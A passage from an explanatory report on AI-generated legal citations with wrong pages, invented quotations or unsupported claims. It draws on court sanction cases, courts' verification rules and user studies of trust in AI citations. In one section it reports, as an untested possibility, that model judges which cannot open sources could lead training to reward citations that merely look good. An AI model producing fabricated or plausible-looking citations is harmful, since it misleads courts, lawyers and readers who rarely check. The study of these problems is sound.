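The Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026) shows how a correction can hide this kind of error. It was a dispute about the payment of legal fees in the state's Court of Chancery:

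1. On 22 January 2026, Richard Rollo, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, filed a brief with false citations, quotations and statements of law.
2. On 27 January, the defendants pointed out the errors.
3. On 28 January, Rollo admitted using AI and filed a corrected brief. It no longer had quotation marks around the false statements, but it still attributed the same statements to the same cases.
4. On 29 January, Rollo told the court that the cases were real and supported the arguments, and complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors privately first.

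One of the remaining citations was to *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for a principle about the financial interests of company managers. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, found no such principle in the decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

In the terms of the five checks, the correction turned a false quotation into an unsupported claim. This made the error harder to catch and the brief no more accurate, because a text search can expose a false quotation, but someone has to read the case to find an unsupported claim.

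The plaintiffs won the fee dispute anyway. In November, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally but did not hold the firm responsible, because it had a policy on checking AI output and had trained its staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, adds that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee.

### Wrong pages in sanction orders

Judges sometimes mention a wrong page while criticising something more serious. The clearest example is *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer, had used AI to write a brief about which documents the court could consider. Judge Numbers found fault with eight citations in the brief, which between them referred to three real decisions.

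One of these citations gave pages 295 and 296 of *Sierra Club v. Department of the Interior*, but the opinion ends on page 295. A reader can find that error by checking the opinion's page range. The judge mentioned it and also found that the statement Renfer attributed to the case appears nowhere in the opinion.

Another citation gave the right page but the wrong words. Renfer quoted page 201 of *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal* as limiting review to the record that "was before the agency". The court actually wrote "was available to the agency", and said that review is only "typically" limited to that record. It then explained why courts often look further in environmental cases. A reader who turned to the cited page would have found the qualification that the brief left out.

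Renfer first blamed the errors on an unfinished draft and did not admit using AI until the judge went through them at a hearing. The legal arguments in the brief were valid, so the judge relied on the court's general power to punish abuse instead of the usual rule against unfounded arguments. Renfer had already lost the government job, and the judge issued a public reprimand without a fine.

A page error also appears in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disciplined two immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds. Their briefs cited two nonexistent cases and misused several real ones. One brief quoted page 1167 of *Bandari v. INS* as holding that an asylum applicant's "failure to remember non-material details" cannot justify disbelieving the applicant. The real sentence is on page 1166 and concerns a minor inconsistency about where the persecution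 took place.

The citation was therefore one page off as well as partly invented. The judges gave the correct page in a footnote but criticised only the wording. This is weak evidence of how they would treat a wrong page by itself, because they didn't need to decide that question.

A wrong number gets more attention when it prevents the reader from finding the case. Above the Law describes an order in which a judge complained about cases that "technically exist but cannot be found at his provided citation". One citation to a real case about animal welfare led to an unrelated criminal matter. Comparing the case name with the citation exposes that error, whereas a wrong pinpoint still leads to the right opinion. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025) quotes Judge Robinson, in the patent case *Lexos v. Overstock*, listing "nonexistent and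 incorrect citations" as one kind of defect. That phrase could include wrong pages, but the article gives no example.

### Courts that number their paragraphs

In England, Canada and Australia, a wrong pinpoint should be easier to prove, because paragraph numbers are part of the judgment. The known cases from these countries mostly concern larger errors:

- In England, the Upper Tribunal referred a lawyer to the professional regulator in the November 2025 case *R (Munir)*. Charlotin records one invented authority and four misrepresented ones.
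- In Canada, a lawyer in *Small Moves Canada v. Garner* relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". The tribunal found that no such Act exists and declined to consider it, according to Charlotin.
- In Australia, a person without a lawyer cited four invented cases and misrepresented two others in the January 2026 tax case *Smith and Commissioner of Taxation*.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), covers a wider sample of UK cases. About 64% of the 100 entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that some of the errors are only suspected to come from AI. Most entries come from tribunals, where many of the people appearing cannot easily afford legal help or a subscription to a case database.

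Neither list has a category for wrong paragraph numbers. Such errors may be rare in these courts, or judges may find the right paragraph without mentioning the error.

### Whether courts punish what is easy to detect

The January sample is only weak evidence that judges notice invented cases more easily than other errors. All but three of its 50 decisions involved a fabricated item, and anyone can expose an invented case with a search. But the sample comes from a database of hallucinations, which people mostly associate with invented cases, so it would contain many of them even if judges noticed every kind of error equally well.

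Even invented cases can go unnoticed at first. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not mention the two nonexistent decisions in their answering brief, and Rounds discovered them while preparing for the hearing. The judges wrote that subtler errors "may prove more dangerous" in the long run, because attorneys and judges are more likely to miss them. A real case cited for the wrong point is therefore more likely to go unpunished than an invented one.

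The Oregon Court of Appeals set penalties for false references in Chief Judge Lagesen's *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that each false citation costs a lawyer $500, while a false quotation or a false statement of law costs $1,000. False quotations and statements of law take more work to detect than false citations.

This is a sensible way to deter them. Suppose judges catch every invented case but only half of the false statements of law. The expected penalty is then the same for each:

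- invented case: 1.0 × $500 = $500
- false statement of law: 0.5 × $1,000 = $500

The Oregon judges based the amounts on other courts' decisions, not on this calculation, and the real detection rates are unknown. Still, the tariff is clear evidence that penalties don't simply rise with how easy an error is to detect.

The court later applied the tariff to a brief with 15 invented cases. According to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*, the fine could have been $16,500, but the court reduced it to $10,000 and noted the lawyer's serious health problems. Fifteen cases at $500 come to $7,500, so the remaining $9,000 would correspond to nine false quotations or statements of law.

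In most of the other orders, the lawyer's behaviour after the discovery mattered more than the type of error. Sethi and Rounds called the invented cases typing errors and at first denied that anyone had used AI. The court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that prompt disclosure might have led to a lighter penalty. Judge Numbers describes a public defender who reported invented cases in a court document before anyone asked. The court let the lawyer file a corrected version.

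Honesty also affects the size of fines. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Which errors reach a judge thus depends largely on whether someone detects them, while the penalty depends more on the lawyer's candour, the number of errors and the cost to the other side.

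### The case for leniency

Lawyers cited wrong pages long before AI. One brief, for example, cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68. A reader who does not find the passage there only has to turn the page, so a fine for such a slip would be far out of proportion to the harm it caused.

Existing law is compatible with this view. The judges in *LNU* said that not every minor typing error in a citation breaks the rules. They added that a lawyer who rearranges sentences can attach a quotation to the wrong case, but they did not decide how they would treat that mistake. In *Jakes*, Judge Stickman, quoting an earlier decision, wrote that "merely incorrect legal statements" do not justify sanctions under the relevant part of the federal rules. Brinsa notes that a New York bill on false authorities in judges' own rulings would exempt immaterial clerical errors.

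Strict penalties could also make citations less useful. A lawyer who risks a fine for giving a wrong page number, but not for omitting one, has a reason to leave page numbers out, as Deloitte did when it replaced its faulty footnotes. Courts that want precise references need to tolerate some honest mistakes.

The main argument against leniency is that a lawyer can use "typing error" as an excuse for not reading the source. Sethi claimed to have meant *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198, when the brief cited "*Eduardo v. Garland*", 28 F.4th 742. The judges rejected this explanation because the name, volume and page were all different. A similar comparison works for pinpoints, where writing 1167 for 1166 could easily be a slip but a typing error can't explain an invented quotation on that page.

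A wrong pinpoint can also cause harm. In a citation to a statute, it can change which rule the lawyer relies on. Many wrong page numbers in one brief take time to sort out, even if each error is minor. Judge Numbers said that some judges lack the time to check every citation and that some clients cannot pay their lawyers to do it.

The lawyers in *LNU* argued that the faulty citations supported minor points. The judges rejected that argument too, because every claim in a brief needs a real authority. The errors did not change the result, since the petitioners won their appeal. But the faulty citations involved invented and misused cases, and the judges' reasoning is less persuasive when a brief cites the wrong page of the right case, because the authority exists and supports the claim.

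A proportionate response would therefore depend on what a correction reveals. If the passage is on the next page, the lawyer should only have to correct the number. If a brief has several wrong pages, the judge has good reason to make the lawyer check every citation. If the passage does not exist, the problem is a false statement about the law rather than a wrong page number.

### What lawyers must verify

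Courts differ on whether the duties they impose cover locators. UNC Law Library reports that the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's court rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". An accurate citation would normally include the right page, but the quoted words do not mention pages.

The Ninth Circuit required a narrower certificate from Sethi, Rounds and the other lawyers in their firm. For two years, every filing must state whether anyone used AI and name the tool. The signing lawyer must also certify that they personally reviewed the filing and that all citations and quotations "refer to existing authority", which could be true even if every page number were wrong.

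| Duty | Must the source exist? | Must the locator be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's 2026 rule | Yes | Probably, as part of an accurate citation |
| Certificate in *LNU* | Yes | No |
| Ninth Circuit's duty to read cited authorities | Yes | Not expressly |
| Delaware's Rule 11(b), on what a signature certifies | Yes | No, if existing law supports the argument |
| England's 2001 practice direction | Not stated | Yes, the advocate must identify the relevant parts of the judgment |

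The duty to read the authorities is stricter than the *LNU* certificate. According to the Ninth Circuit, whoever files a brief must read everything it cites and make sure that each authority is real, properly attributed and accurately represented. A lawyer who opens the cited page will notice if the passage is not there, but one who reads the whole opinion or searches it for a phrase may confirm the point without checking the page number.

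The chief prosecutor in Renfer's district similarly instructed staff to check each quotation or proposition in the actual source with their own eyes. Doing so would have caught all eight faulty citations, although the instruction does not mention page numbers either.

The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a special rule for AI that would have required a certificate, but decided against it, according to Vaquill. Under the American Bar Association's guidance, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. This flexibility makes sense for rough research, but the reader of a filed brief cannot tell which citations someone has checked.

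Official definitions of false authority can also leave out wrong page numbers. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* covers invented citations, quotations that are not in the cited source, and statements of law not reasonably related to that source. An accurate quotation from the right case, cited to the wrong page, fits none of these descriptions.

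The English practice direction has the opposite emphasis, as does the Ohio court's request for pinpoint pages. Both call for a locator, but including one doesn't prove that anyone checked it. A court could go further by requiring a copy of each cited page with the supporting words marked. The lawyer would then have to find the passage before filing, and the judge could check it without a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis.

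## Whether precise references earn more trust than they deserve

Judges and opposing lawyers have good reason to look up a cited page, but people who read a chatbot's answer rarely look it up. Experiments show that citations make people trust AI answers slightly more, and that readers often fail to notice bad citations. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a page or paragraph number raises trust further.

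### What counts as over-trust

Over-trust is readers' average confidence that references support their claims, minus the share that do. Suppose readers give 100 references an average 85% chance of supporting their claims. If only 70 of the references do, over-trust is 15 percentage points. If 95 do, it is −10 points, and the readers are too sceptical.

Readers' confidence and the error rate have to be measured on the same references. Readers may be very confident about citations to famous cases, which models usually get right. Comparing that confidence with the error rate for obscure cases would make readers seem too trusting when they are not.

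Readers can also over-trust a full reference more than the name of the Act alone when they are equally confident in both. The hypothetical model from earlier names the right Act in 98% of its citations but gives the full reference correctly in only 79%. If readers are 90% confident in both, they under-trust the name of the Act by 8 points and over-trust the full reference by 11.

Trust also differs from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. A lawyer may doubt a page number but use it anyway because the deadline is in an hour. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI output and underreliance as rejecting correct output, and says underreliance can be just as harmful.

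### Experiments on citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw answers with no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when participants hovered over it. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search for the answer's text, while others saw random ones from earlier participants' questions.

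Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence for this is weak. They do not seem to have tested the 0.13 directly. Their analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The lower figure for random citations suggests that some readers did notice the poor quality.

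A larger experiment gives stronger evidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults nine answers each, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI search feature, and one randomly chosen group saw them with clickable references. The references raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, while highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer lowered it by 0.16 points.

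Li and Aral also prepared a second version of the answer to seven of the nine questions, each with one faulty link. Each person in the reference group saw three of these altered answers. The link was broken or invented in five of the seven and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not significant.

The wording of the answers stayed the same, so this is good evidence that readers' trust did not follow the quality of the references. However, only one link per answer was faulty, and a reader who didn't click it was unlikely to notice. Both experiments also measured trust in the answer on a scale that can't be compared with an accuracy rate, so they show how citations change trust but not how large over-trust is.

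### Which answers people prefer

In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people asked a question, compared two anonymous answers from models that could search the web, and voted for the better one. The researchers collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. For about 800 conversations, they used an AI model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

Answers with more supporting citations won more often, but so did answers with more irrelevant ones. The two associations were almost equally strong, with coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273. In the statistical model used, either coefficient means that an answer with one standard deviation more of that kind of citation would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal answer.

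Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers also won more often, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. The votes show that irrelevant citations do not put users off much, but they do not prove that these citations made users prefer an answer.

Researchers judging answers in science had different preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who had access to the cited sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. A similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

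In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also marked down answers whose citation numbers did not match the reference list. This suggests that people who know a field are harder to impress with many references. It does not show that they notice when a real source fails to support a claim, because a reader can see mismatched numbers without opening a source.

Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four language models, which could not open the sources. More varied citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, a larger effect than among the researchers. Developers use such judgements to train models, so if the judging model never reads the sources, training could reward citations that look good over ones that are correct, though Hou and colleagues did not test this.

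### How often readers check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations of 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check, so fewer people probably read the source. Of the participants who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

People who checked the citations reported less trust in the answer. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Finding a random citation did not noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

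Li and Aral recorded all clicks on each page but did not count opened links separately. The group with references made 0.33 more clicks and spent six seconds longer per answer. If all the extra clicks were on links, people opened about one link for every three answers. Both differences shrank as participants worked through the nine questions.

People seem to check sources even less outside experiments. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

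Peer reviewers also check some citations more carefully than others, partly depending on how much they trust the authors' references, according to *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026). In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of literature review software, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in AI summaries without further checking, although the software has mandatory checkpoints.

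*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the system more tended to use the underlying evidence less. The correlation was modest (−0.29), but it means that readers with the most confidence in a wrong reference are probably the least likely to discover the error.

### Whole documents, pages and paragraphs

A direct test would show readers the same claims with three kinds of reference: the document alone, the document with a page, and the document with a paragraph. Researchers would make a known share of the references wrong, ask readers how confident they were, and record how long they spent checking and which errors they found. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) uses similar measures to compare tools for checking AI answers, but does not vary how precise the references are.

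The closest experiment is the user study in *eTracer* (2026). Thirty people read AI answers next to their sources and decided whether to include each sentence. Of the 35 sentences, 15 had only supporting evidence in the sources. The other 20 also had evidence against them, so the right decision was to leave them out. Participants worked with the plain source, with the supporting sentences highlighted, or with both supporting and conflicting sentences highlighted.

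The last column shows over-trust in these decisions, calculated from the study's averages as the share of sentences participants accepted minus the 43% they should have accepted.

| Highlighting | Time per task | Good sentences accepted | Conflicting sentences rejected | Excess acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114.2 s | 73.0% | 27.9% | 30 points |
| Supporting evidence | 90.7 s | 77.6% | 23.4% | 34 points |
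| Supporting and conflicting evidence | 116.9 s | 85.8% | 51.9% | 21 points |

Highlighting the supporting evidence made checking about a fifth faster but did not help people find conflicts. They may have found slightly fewer, although the difference was not significant. Pointing out the conflicts as well more than doubled the share that people caught. A pinpoint citation similarly directs the reader to the passage the writer chose and away from any passage that contradicts it.

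The study provides limited evidence about pinpoints. Its highlights came from human annotations and were always right, so participants never encountered a wrong one. The sources were also short, and a highlighted sentence is easier to find than a numbered page in a printed volume.

*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link parts of an AI answer to facts in the question. The highlights cut checking time by nearly a quarter but made people more inclined to believe the answer, even when it was wrong. They are only a rough substitute for citations because they pointed to the question rather than an outside source.

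Precise citations from real models can be hard to use. In Wang and colleagues' test of citation sizes, each statement in one set cited about nine separate sentences. A reader would have to find them all, though only 30% to 39% were relevant. When the researchers checked 200 statements themselves, they often had to read beyond the cited text if the citation was very short, and they had to search within it if the citation was very long. They describe this as an impression and call the effect of citation size on human checking an open question.

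#### Evidence from other fields

Psychologists have studied whether irrelevant detail makes a statement more convincing. In 1989, Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus reported that trivial details in a witness's account, such as what someone had bought in a shop, could influence the verdicts of mock jurors who read about a trial. In a 2014 study, Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found that people take precise numbers as a sign that the speaker is confident.

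Both results make it plausible that "at [59]" sounds more reliable than a bare case name. But jurors could not check what the witness remembered, whereas a reader can look up paragraph 59. Lawyers also expect pinpoints by convention, so they may infer little from one about the writer's confidence.

In a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, adding fake references to AI answers led both human and model judges to change some of their verdicts. The study compared answers with and without a reference, so it does not show whether a more precise fake reference would have been more persuasive.

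### The case for precise references

The best argument for pinpoint citations is that they make claims quick to check. A reader can check one paragraph in a minute, but may need an hour to establish that a long judgment does not support a claim. *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations* (2024) makes this argument for AI answers. If a citation covers a whole sentence, readers have to work out which part the source supports.

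Some experimental evidence supports this. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that shows where on a web page the evidence for an AI answer is. With the extension, people correctly judged 86% of right answers, up from 71%, and 70% of wrong answers, up from 60%. They confirmed right answers faster and took about as long as before on wrong ones. The extension improved people's judgement of both right and wrong answers, unlike the highlights in *eTracer* that showed only supporting evidence.

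*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an earlier study with a similar result for sources in general. Explanations from an AI system raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources made people less likely to accept wrong ones.

A wrong pinpoint is also easier to expose than a wrong reference to a whole document. A reader who finds nothing relevant on the cited page can point to that specific error, while one who skims a 40-page opinion and finds nothing may assume they missed the passage. So even if precise references contain more errors, those errors may be caught sooner.

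### Why the answer depends on who looks

Precision could increase over-trust among people who never open a reference and reduce it among those who do. Let q be the share of readers who open the reference. Let b be the rise in over-trust among those who do not, whether because they are more confident or because the precise reference is less accurate. Let r be the fall among those who do. The average change is:

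(1 − q) × b − q × r

Precision reduces over-trust on average only if q is greater than b/(b + r). Suppose r is 10 points, the same as the gain on wrong answers in PageGuide, and b is 1 point. The break-even rate is then 1/11, or about 9%, which is close to the 9.8% of answers for which participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment pointed at a citation.

At the 1% rate that Pew found for Google's summaries, precision would reduce over-trust only if b were below about 0.1 points. That seems unlikely, since models get precise locators wrong more often than they name the wrong source. So in ordinary chatbot answers, a page number written from memory probably adds to over-trust. The values of b and r are guesses, though, and more people might check if checking were easier.

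The calculation is different for documents with many readers, because one person who finds an error can warn the others. Suppose that each of 20 readers has a 10% chance of opening a faulty reference. With a pinpoint, a reader who opens it notices the error 80% of the time, and without one, 30% of the time. If the readers act independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the error is:

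- with a pinpoint: 1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%
- without a pinpoint: 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Some readers of court filings and government reports actively look for mistakes. An academic and a journalist were enough to expose the false references in Deloitte's report. A private chatbot answer usually has only one reader, so its references go unchecked if that person doesn't open the source.
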